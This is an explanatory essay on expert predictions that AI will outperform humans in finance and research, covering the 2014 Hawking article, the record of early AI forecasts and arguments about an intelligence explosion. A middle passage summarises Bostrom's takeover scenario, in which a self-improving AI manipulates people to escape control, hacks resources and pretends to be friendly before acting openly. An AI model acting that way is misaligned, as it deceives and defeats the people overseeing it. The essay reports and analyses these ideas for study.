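# Expert predictions that AI will outperform humans in financial markets and scientific research

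## What did scientists and public figures predict?

Predictions that machines will outthink people are about as old as the computer, and most concern intelligence in general. A more specific version names investing and scientific research, where success can be seen in the money earned or discoveries made. The usual reference is a short newspaper article from spring 2014 by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

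Three of the four were physicists. Hawking was a director of research at Cambridge and worked on quantum gravity. Tegmark and Wilczek were professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Wilczek had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the strong nuclear force. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, was the only one whose field was AI. They were prompted by *Transcendence*, a science-fiction film then in cinemas, in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was tempting but might be the worst mistake in history.

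The mix of authors affects how much weight readers should give the article. In *Prometheus Wired*, an essay on a later book by Tegmark, Impett remarks that popularisers of science are nearly always physicists, and usually cosmologists. A physicist can speak with authority on whether the laws of nature allow a machine to think better than a brain, but has no special knowledge of how soon engineers will build one or whether it would beat a hedge fund.

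In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes how the article came about. Wilczek suggested an opinion piece to make the subject harder to ignore. The New York Times and many other American newspapers rejected it, so Tegmark posted it on his Huffington Post blog, and Arianna Huffington put it at the top of the site's front page. That version, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), was online by 22 April. On 1 May, the British newspaper The Independent published the version cited as Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), under a headline that began *Stephen Hawking* and asked whether people were taking AI seriously enough. Both versions contain the same sentence about markets and researchers.

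The article was also a call for more research on the risks of AI, which, it argued, hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was studying seriously. One of the four was the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and others had founded that year. Another was Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Moss (2014), in a notice for the university's philosophy faculty, lists Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as members of its advisory board. The article's purpose helps to explain why it contains so little forecasting. Tegmark argues that the risk need only be more than negligible to justify a modest research budget, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire.

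### What the article claims

The sentence begins, "One can imagine such technology outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers", and continues with machines that manipulate leaders better than people can and develop weapons that humans cannot understand.

"One can imagine" is a very weak claim, because it gives no date or probability and no later event could refute it. "Such technology" refers to the machines described just before it, which have superhuman intelligence and repeatedly improve their own design, an idea the authors credit to the mathematician Irving Good. The sentence therefore concerns only what machines might do after they have passed human ability, not trading software or laboratory tools of the kind that existed in 2014.

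The prediction also includes no measure of success. A machine might "outsmart" markets by earning somewhat more than an index fund, or by earning so much that nobody else could profit. It might "out-invent" one good laboratory or the whole of science. Anyone judging whether the prediction came true has to choose among these very different achievements.

The text lists the invention of new things among the threats from AI, next to weapons. A few paragraphs earlier, it presents the same ability as the great hope, because everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, and AI that magnified this intelligence might help to end war, disease and poverty.

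Around this one sentence the article makes claims of four kinds, which the later debate often ran together:

- That such AI is possible. No physical law, according to the authors, prevents particles from computing better than they do in a human brain.
- That it will come by some date. Here the article is at its vaguest. The achievements of the day "will probably pale against what the coming decades will bring", which is a forecast about AI in general and sets no deadline for superhuman machines.
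- That it will act on its own. In the long term, the authors write, the impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all".
- That it will be dangerous. Success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last.

An AI system can have superhuman intelligence, act on its own or be dangerous without having the other two properties. A program could find better drugs than any chemist and still do nothing until a chemist asked it to. Autonomous weapons, which militaries were then considering, would choose and attack targets without a person's decision, and they would be dangerous even without superhuman intelligence.

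The article comes closest to giving a date in an analogy. If an alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on, yet the article says this is more or less how humanity is treating AI. The comparison works only if superhuman machines are also on their way. It suggests a timetable of decades, which the article never defends.

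Several accounts of the article added to or altered its claims. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* said that computers more powerful than the brain were likely in "the coming decades", joining the claim about physics to a phrase from a different paragraph. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre and one of the four institutes that the article praised, replaced "one can imagine" with "could", credited Hawking alone, and left the human researchers out of its quotation. Global Trading, a trade magazine for the securities industry, reported in *The New Realm of Artificial Intelligence* that Hawking had raised the possibility of markets running out of control if AI took them over. That is a worry about market stability, whereas the article describes a machine that outperforms other market participants. The blogger Wei was more careful in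 *We should take Skynet seriously*, presenting the passage as a warning about the end point of an extrapolation.

As landmarks of recent progress, the authors list self-driving cars, the 2011 victory of IBM's Watson over two human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the digital assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. The assistants answered spoken questions and set reminders on a phone. None of these systems invested money or did research, and Global Trading described AI as "not widespread in the financial markets" at the time. The authors called the landmarks mere symptoms of an arms race in information technology, which rested on record investment and a maturing theory. Their case for rapid progress was therefore based on investment, theory and achievements in other fields.

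Tegmark also had a more personal reason. In January 2014 he visited DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had just bought for about $650 million. Its founder, Demis Hassabis, wanted to "solve intelligence". Tegmark writes that seeing the office full of researchers gave him a visceral feeling that success was a real possibility. His impression may turn out to be right, but readers can't check it as evidence.

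### Four terms

Much of the later argument depends on three terms for how capable a machine is. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means an AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Definitions vary, and Tegmark's is among the most demanding, requiring the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as humans. *High-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, is used in surveys of AI researchers to mean AI that performs at or above human level across different kinds of work, though the exact definition differs between surveys. A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

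In an *intelligence explosion*, AI systems become good enough at AI research to produce better AI systems, those do still better research, and ability rises rapidly to superintelligence. This loop is called *recursive self-improvement*. The 2014 article takes the word "singularity" from the writer Vernor Vinge, and Tegmark treats it as a synonym for intelligence explosion.

The prediction about markets and research fits none of these terms exactly. Research is a cognitive task, so a forecast of AGI, as Tegmark defines it, is also a forecast that machines will at least match human researchers. But a machine could match or beat researchers without being an AGI. A system might be the best chemist in the world and unable to drive a car or run a meeting, and Tegmark would call that *narrow* intelligence. It is doubtful that a forecast of AGI implies success in markets, because a market price already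 pools the judgement of many people, and a machine only as good as one of them would have no obvious edge over it.

### Bostrom's list of abilities

Later in 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence*, which turned the article's four examples into something closer to a theory. One chapter asks which abilities would matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of that chapter for an online reading group, gives six, which Bostrom calls superpowers:

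- intelligence amplification, with which the machine raises its own intelligence;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition;
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control;
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure;
- technology research, which could yield weapons, spying equipment or spacecraft;
- economic productivity, which would pay for the takeover.

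Bostrom's list overlaps closely with the newspaper article's. Outsmarting markets would be one form of economic productivity, out-inventing researchers and building strange weapons both belong to technology research, and manipulating leaders is on both lists. But Bostrom also sets a threshold, which the article does not. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A fund that beat every other fund would fall far short of this, as would a program that made more discoveries than any single university.

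Bostrom also describes how a machine might acquire these abilities. A system with one strong skill can use it to gain others, so an AI that excels at AI research could build itself social skills. In the chapter's takeover scenario, researchers first make a "seed" AI that becomes more and more helpful in improving itself. At some point it does most of the improving, an intelligence explosion follows, and it perhaps develops any superpowers it still lacks. It then makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly, and finally acts openly. Money and inventions are means to an end in this scenario. Bostrom's list does not cover how much richer or more knowledgeable the world would become under AI that people controlled, and it does not include a date.

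Members of the reading group, who were amateurs, argued about the financial prediction. One feared that an AI would trade shares so well that it gathered trillions of dollars, giving its owners the power to fund research into more general and more powerful AI. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets, or go back to people signing paper on a trading floor, before it tolerated such dominance. Finance does differ from scientific research in this respect, because other traders can stop trading with an AI that always wins, while an experiment has no opponent who can withdraw.

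*Life 3.0*, a book by one of the 2014 sentence's authors, gives the fullest picture of what that sentence might mean. It repeats the four examples almost word for word and adds that a machine would need only an internet connection, not a robot body, for any of them. The book opens with a fictional story about a superintelligent computer, Prometheus. As Impett recounts it, Prometheus earns money through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then publishes computer-generated films, and sets off a technology boom by feeding research reports to human researchers a few at a time. In the story, superhuman inventions reach people through the ordinary economy without their knowing where the inventions came from.

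### Musk, Hawking and Gates

Tegmark credits the Huffington Post's front page with starting a wave of media coverage that lasted for the rest of 2014. The famous people who joined in mostly repeated the warning about AI's dangers and left out the predictions about financial markets and research.

Elon Musk, who ran the rocket company SpaceX and the car maker Tesla, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter on 2 August 2014 and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". That autumn he told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon". Tegmark, who was there, recalls that Musk talked about space for an hour and made the remark at the very end, in answer to a student's off-topic question; most of the media reported only that remark. Both statements are only about danger, with no date and no mention of what AI would produce.

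Hawking returned to the subject in an interview broadcast by the BBC on 2 December. The occasion was new software for his speech system, which used a basic form of AI. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes him: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." According to AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014), he said that existing primitive forms of AI had proved very useful, but that full AI would "take off on its own" and redesign itself faster and faster. He said that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

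Hawking made a stronger claim in the interview than in the article he had signed in the spring. He now said that machines "would" improve themselves once people had built full AI, not just that they "could", but he still used "could" when describing the danger. He addressed productivity only by implication, since a machine that redesigns itself is doing AI research faster than people can. He did not mention markets or any other science.

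Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, answered questions on Reddit in January 2015. He expected that machines would first do many jobs for people without being superintelligent, which he thought would be good if society managed it well. A few decades later, he expected, they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. His prediction was about jobs in general, and he made none about trading or scientific discovery.

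Gates's timescale of decades was typical. Tegmark writes that most people on record as worried about superhuman AI guessed it was at least decades away, although newspaper readers could easily think they believed it was imminent. Of these statements, only Hawking's set a deadline. At the 2015 Zeitgeist conference in London, he said that computers would overtake humans within the next 100 years, which means by 2115.

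## How had earlier predictions of this kind fared?

The 2014 article did not say when machines would out-invent people, but several earlier forecasters gave dates. Enough of those dates have passed to check their accuracy.

### Ten years for a theorem

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, another AI pioneer, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

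Operations research uses mathematics to plan things like factory schedules. Simon complained that it worked only on well-structured problems, which have explicit quantities, a clear goal and a known method of solution. Most important business decisions have none of these, so executives rely on judgement and hunches. Simon claimed that computers could now learn to do the same by using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often lead to a solution but don't guarantee one. His main evidence was a program that he, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written to find proofs of mathematical theorems. He admitted that there were still very few successful examples.

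He then predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

Simon's chess prediction is the easiest to grade. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, as the economics blog Conversable Economist notes in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Deep Blue never held the world title, but the win is close enough to what Simon meant, and it came 30 years after his deadline. It also mattered less than people in the 1950s would have expected, because Deep Blue could only play chess. Early researchers had believed that whoever understood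 great chess playing would understand the core of human thought, according to a history of the field quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

Simon's forecast that a computer would discover and prove an important theorem is the closest to "out-inventing human researchers", and whether it came true depends on what counts as "important". In *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, a review from the 2000s, Colton concluded that no computer had both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians accepted as important. Computers had done each separately, finding some important conjectures and some proofs of well-known results. In 1976, for instance, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check around 1,500 configurations. But mathematicians had been trying to prove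 this since at least 1879, so the computer hadn't discovered the theorem. Simon therefore missed his deadline by decades. Colton's review is too old to show whether an AI system of the 2020s has since met the forecast.

Fortune (1958) published a more cautious version of the same prediction, that a computer might "someday" discover and prove a new theorem. With no deadline and no requirement that the theorem be important, this version has come true. Colton describes programs that found and proved new results, some of them potentially important.

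The other two forecasts are hard to grade. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in the style of Palestrina in 1957, and a judge whom Simon trusted found the results aesthetically interesting. Whether any computer music had "considerable" value by 1967 depends on which critics one asks. Grading the psychology forecast would first require deciding which theories to count. These problems are common. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to measure the accuracy of old long-range forecasts but could learn little, because the wording was often too imprecise and the data needed to check it were often missing.

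### Twenty years for any work

Simon's other famous forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, which makes the deadline 1985, but Muehlhauser quotes it from a 1960 text, which makes it 1980. The online reading guide *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001* treats *The Shape of Automation* as another title for Simon's earlier book *The New Science of Management Decision*, which would explain the two dates.

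Taken literally, the forecast failed on either date. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 magazine article describing how hard it still was to get even simple, narrow AI programs to work. But the forecast comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep, and Simon's predictions about that were much better. He relied on *comparative advantage*, the economic principle that work should go to whoever is relatively best at it. A manager who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, if her advantage in managing is larger. In the same way, people could keep jobs even if machines could do everything, as long as the machines' advantage was greater in other work. Simon expected people to keep work on rough ground, some problem-solving without fixed procedures, and services that depend on face-to-face contact.

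Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that Simon's predictions about the job market had held up remarkably well, perhaps unlike his better-known ones about AI. This doesn't support Simon's claim about what machines would be technically able to do, which he stated separately and without qualification.

Irving Good's forecasts are less famous but closer to the 2014 sentence. According to Muehlhauser, Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which means between about 1972 and 1989. It would then design better machines, and people would hand over to them all the problems of science and technology. In 1962 he predicted 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years, and even that range ended in 2004. His 1965 argument for why machines would improve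 themselves doesn't depend on any of these dates.

Some of the worst forecasts attributed to this period may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article, which also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and says a robot was ready to explore the moon when it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", which was wrong on any ordinary reading of "generation".

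Not everyone shared the optimism, and a careful outsider in the 1960s could have found grounds for doubt. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer from any that existed. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no computer expert, heard Minsky and John McCarthy make their case that year and asked, "how long do we have to wait?" In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long attack on the methods of the day. Muehlhauser had expected to find it weak, but thought it largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. In a 1972 poll of computer scientists, most respondents expected human-level machines to take more than 20 years.

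### The first programs that did research

While forecasters argued about dates, a few groups built programs to do some of a scientist's work.

DENDRAL, a program begun at Stanford in 1965, helped chemists identify molecules. A mass spectrometer breaks up a molecule and records the masses of the pieces, and the chemist has to work out the molecule's structure from them. DENDRAL used rules from chemists to exclude impossible structures, listed the rest, predicted what the spectrometer would record for each, and ranked them by how well they fitted the actual data. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, inferred new rules about how certain families of molecules break apart, which the team published in a chemistry journal. These rules were new scientific knowledge, but in a very small area. To extend DENDRAL to another kind of molecule, people had to work out and enter the relevant chemistry.

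AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the mid-1970s, had no particular problem to solve. It started with 115 basic concepts, mostly about sets, each with blank slots for things like examples and generalisations. It chose a promising slot, tried to fill it, and kept whatever its rules rated as interesting. When it found very few examples of equal sets, it loosened equality to "has the same length as", a first step towards the idea of number. AM went on to reach prime numbers and some well-known conjectures, but it couldn't prove anything. It then slowed down, because Lenat had written its rules for sets and they were little help with its new concepts.

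Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could change its own rules. It designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981, with Lenat discarding its worse ideas. Lenat and a colleague later attributed AM's success to the way it stored concepts, as short pieces of code in the programming language LISP. Small changes to such code often happen to produce meaningful mathematics, but in most other fields random changes to a program produce nonsense. Colton lists both AM and EURISKO among mathematics programs that people had not used for discovery tasks.

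Simon himself worked on BACON, which Pat Langley began in the late 1970s to look for laws in tables of numbers. It had two main rules. If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other; if one rises as the other falls, multiply them. Given each planet's distance from the sun, *D*, and the time it takes to go round, *P*, the program proceeded like this:

1. *D* and *P* rise together, so it computed *D/P*.
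2. *D/P* falls as *D* rises, so it multiplied them to get *D²/P*.
3. *D²/P* rises as *D/P* falls, so it multiplied those to get *D³/P²*.
4. *D³/P²* is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law.

Kepler took years to find his third law of planetary motion, but he had to work out which quantities mattered, while the program BACON received only two columns of clean numbers.

All of these programs depended on people for the parts of research that are hardest to write down as rules, such as choosing a problem and deciding what to measure. Faster computers wouldn't have removed that dependence. DENDRAL's method of storing specialists' knowledge as rules did spread, and it became the basis of commercial "expert systems". One of them, R1, did only one kind of work, configuring customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, but by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40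 million a year.

### Moravec's and Legg's dates

Forecasts of human-level AI became rare after the early 1970s. In one later collection, Muehlhauser found only three made by named individuals between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. All three were based on extrapolating the growth in computing power to the point where a machine's would match the author's estimate of the human brain's.

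The dates most often associated with Moravec come from his book *Robot*, published in the late 1990s. A bookseller's description in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* gives them as 2040 for machines with human intelligence and 2050 for machines that surpass it, both still in the future.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, predicted a much earlier date. He told an interviewer that "Human level AI will be passed in the mid 2020's", and that many people wouldn't accept that it had happened. At the end of 2011 he gave a probability distribution in which the most likely year was 2025 and the mean was 2028, because of a long tail of later dates. He also expected that within eight years there would be a "proto-AGI", a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. By the end of 2019, separate programs could do most of these things, but no well-known system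 combined them.

His main forecast is harder to grade because he also predicted that many people wouldn't accept the result, so disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is consistent with it. His later statements are a better guide. The Decoder, in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, reports that he now distinguishes two levels. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI can also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. By his own account, then, the mid-2020s were slightly early even for minimal AGI, and machines that match the best scientists would come in the 2030s. That is a small error for a forecast of this age, and his 2011 distribution allowed for it.

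### Armstrong and Sotala's study

Famous forecasts are a poor sample, because people remember the embarrassing ones. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tried to look at the whole record. Two researchers for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year by which the forecaster saw a 50% chance if the prediction gave probabilities.

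The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. The most common range was 16 to 25 years after the prediction, which included 21 of the 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). A cynical explanation is that this distance makes a forecaster's work sound relevant with little risk of being proved wrong before retirement. The forecasts did not support a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Of the 55 forecasts for which the forecaster's lifespan could be estimated, only 12 gave a date within five years of its end.

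Their most quoted conclusion was that experts did no better than amateurs. They based it on the two groups' forecasts looking alike and on both resembling the 15 forecasts that had already failed, but later checks did not support either comparison.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a forecast rested on "expert authority" rather than, for example, a model or an argument. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. Good, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake, and Armstrong redid the count with four groups. Forecasts of 10 to 25 years made up 54% of those from AGI researchers, 47% from futurists, 27% from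 other AI researchers and 13% from everyone else. Forecasts still clustered in that range, but mainly among AGI researchers and futurists.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a less obvious flaw in the comparison with failed forecasts. Suppose that in 1995 one person predicted AI in ten years and another predicted it in thirty. By 2012 the first forecast had failed, but the second couldn't have failed yet. A set of failed forecasts will therefore always contain too many short-range ones, however good the other forecasts are. If the full collection nevertheless looks like the failed set, the newer forecasts must differ from the older ones, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

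AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection, cut from 95 forecasts to 65 by removing duplicates and other unsuitable entries. Forecasts from before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. This is weak evidence against the forecasters' reliability, since people who were learning from events should have changed their estimates as time passed. The six forecasts from before 1980 were more optimistic than the rest, and all of them put AI less than 30 years away. Among forecasts since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* adds that people who worked in AI were generally at least a decade more optimistic than outsiders, though these differences don't show which group is right.

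Even the cleaned collection draws on few sources. By Muehlhauser's count, 46 of the 65 forecasts came from three: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the collection worked for an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded. The 65 forecasts are also a very small share of all public predictions, which an estimate cited in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) puts at around 1,300 by 2018. People who volunteer a forecast tend to give dates roughly a decade earlier than survey respondents do, according to AI Impacts, perhaps because those with exciting views are keener to publish them.

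### What a poor record implies

Armstrong and Sotala also give reasons to distrust these dates that don't depend on the faulty spreadsheet. They draw on psychological research showing that experts judge well when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, as project managers do. Nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. They also argue that people can predict progress fairly well when it takes only steady work, but not when it needs a new idea. A forecast based on computing power, like Moravec's, assumes that AI needs only steady work, which may be true but would have to be shown.

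None of this favours long forecasts over short ones. A sceptic confident that AI won't match scientists before 2100 has had no more feedback than an enthusiast confident about 2030. Sceptics have made bad mistakes too. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers couldn't translate between languages because translation needs intuition, but computers now translate routinely. Progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. McCarthy's estimate in the 1970s, between five and 500 years, was probably the most defensible of its time.

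Missed dates don't refute claims that something is possible. Simon was right that a computer could beat the world chess champion, though it didn't happen by 1967 as he predicted. Decades of work with no progress would be some evidence that a goal was out of reach, but AI research has made plenty of progress, mostly later than its founders promised. Good's mistaken expectation that machines would out-invent researchers in 1978 therefore doesn't weaken the claim that "one can imagine" them doing so.

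The timetable of decades in the article's alien analogy is more open to doubt, because forecasters had been giving similar timetables since the 1950s. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated much of Armstrong and Sotala's analysis alongside case studies of five famous predictions. It came out on 25 April 2014, six days before The Independent printed Hawking's warning.

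## What reasons were given that machines could out-invent people?

The reasons that Hawking and his co-authors gave in The Independent amount to four premises:

1. No physical law prevents particles from computing better than they do in a human brain.
2. Everything that civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence.
3. AI research is progressing rapidly, with record investment and a maturing theory behind it.
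4. Machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design.

The premise about physics shows only that such machines are possible. No physical law prevents people from building a city on Mars either, but that does not show when, or whether, anyone will build one.

The philosopher David Chalmers had already made a stronger argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the simulation would then be a human-level AI. This at least describes a way to build such an AI, and it requires a very detailed copy of the brain instead of a theory of how intelligence works.

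The physicist Roger Penrose objected that no computer could reproduce human thought, because the brain relies on unusual quantum processes. Chalmers answers that an AI needn't be an ordinary computer, and that engineers could build devices that use the same processes. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a machine might copy all of a person's behaviour and still have no mind. This objection hardly matters for inventions, since a new drug works whether or not its inventor understood anything.

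The premise about civilisation is a reason to think that a more intelligent machine would be valuable, but a weaker one to think that the machine would need only intelligence to make discoveries, because discoveries have also taken instruments, money and time.

Only the premise about progress and investment bears on when machines might out-invent people, and it supports a forecast of better AI, not necessarily superhuman AI. Chalmers thought in 2010 that faster chips wouldn't be enough. He considered software the biggest bottleneck and wrote that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over half.

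Self-improvement, the idea that the article takes from Good, is what would carry machines from matching human researchers to leaving them far behind.

### Good's argument

Good published his argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It fits into one short passage and has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
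2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Good added to step 5 the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Chalmers omits this condition when he quotes the passage.

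Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, because Good's definition makes the machine a better engineer than any person. The argument has a gap between steps 3 and 4. A better designer will make a better machine, but if the easy improvements come first, later machines could be much better designers and still make slower progress.

Chalmers calls the missing assumption the *proportionality thesis*. Roughly, a gain in intelligence must bring a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. He thinks denying it may be the most promising way to resist the argument. If a 10% gain in intelligence leads to only a 5% gain in the next machine, then 2.5% in the one after, and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% above the starting point.

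The argument also requires that engineers build the first machine by a method that they or the machine can improve. Chalmers points out that biological reproduction doesn't qualify, because it creates human-level intelligence but doing it better wouldn't produce geniuses. Simulating a brain might have the same drawback, since engineers could copy one perfectly without learning how to make it smarter.

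Chalmers's version of the argument is more cautious than Good's. He expects human-level AI within centuries, machines more intelligent than any person within decades of that, and superintelligence within further decades. He assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate ban prevents this. Machines could out-invent people at the second stage, without an intelligence explosion, so a reader can reject step 4 and still accept that part of the 2014 prediction.

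### How strongly ability feeds back

A short equation makes the gap in Good's argument exact:

*dA/dt = cAʳ*

*A* is the machine's ability and *dA/dt* is how fast that ability is rising. The constant *c* sets the overall pace, and *r* is how strongly ability affects the rate of improvement. Ability has no effect when *r* is 0, but when *r* is 1, a machine with twice the ability improves twice as fast.

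Suppose ability starts at 1 and *c* is 0.1 a year, so that ability initially rises by 10% a year whatever *r* is. After *t* years, the equation gives *A* = (1 + 0.05*t*)² for *r* = 0.5, *A* = e^(0.1*t*) for *r* = 1, and *A* = 1/(1 − 0.05*t*)² for *r* = 1.5.

| Year | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
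| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | grows without bound |

In all three cases better machines make faster progress, as Good assumed, but only *r* = 1.5 leads to an explosion. With *r* = 0.5, each doubling of ability takes about 41% longer than the last. With *r* = 1, every doubling takes about seven years. With *r* = 1.5, each takes about 29% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years.

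Bostrom uses a similar equation in *Superintelligence*. In the reading group's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, the rate of change in intelligence equals "optimization power" (the effort going into improvement) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard improvement is). If a machine does all the work on itself and its effort rises in proportion to its ability, *r* is 1 when difficulty stays constant and below 1 when difficulty rises. For *r* to be above 1, improvements must get easier or effort must rise faster than ability.

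Chalmers describes one way that could happen, which he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In this scenario, AI engineers design the chips they run on and double the chips' speed with every two years of work. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and after four years there would have been infinitely many. This corresponds to *r* = 2, because the engineers' speed affects both the size of each gain and how soon it comes. However, factories would have to speed up along with the engineers.

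Nobody in this debate thinks that a machine would become infinitely capable. One of Bostrom's example curves goes to infinity after 18 months, but he wrote that his equations were only illustrations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* also quotes his warning that improvement would get harder near the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner". Chalmers likewise expects physics to end the growth, though he thinks human brains are probably nowhere near the limit. Machines could therefore still far surpass people before the growth stopped.

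### Harder ideas

Economists have estimated *r* for research done by people. The best-known study is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite it as evidence that *r* is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Such industries can keep progressing at a steady rate only by putting more and more effort into research. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues on similar grounds that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has overcome this problem.

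Bostrom's equation suggests that progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if research effort rises faster than the difficulty. When new wheat varieties get harder to find, somebody has to hire more scientists, but better AI can do AI research itself, so effort rises along with difficulty. The estimates for wheat and chips leave out this feedback, so they can't settle the value of *r* for AI.

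This shows only that *r* could be above 1 for AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of software and AI algorithms have also found that progress isn't self-sustaining when AI's own contribution to research is left out. Whether it becomes self-sustaining then depends on how large that contribution is.

If ideas get harder to find, that would mainly delay machines. In the example above, a machine with *r* = 0.5 still reaches 100 times its original ability, but it takes 180 years, compared with 46 years at *r* = 1 and 18 years at *r* = 1.5. Harder ideas would therefore be a good reason to doubt an explosion, but a much weaker reason to doubt that machines will ever out-invent people.

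### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, raised a different objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues against treating intelligence as a "brain in jar" that can grow regardless of its situation. He notes that children who grow up in the wild don't develop human intelligence, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes and answers his essay point by point.

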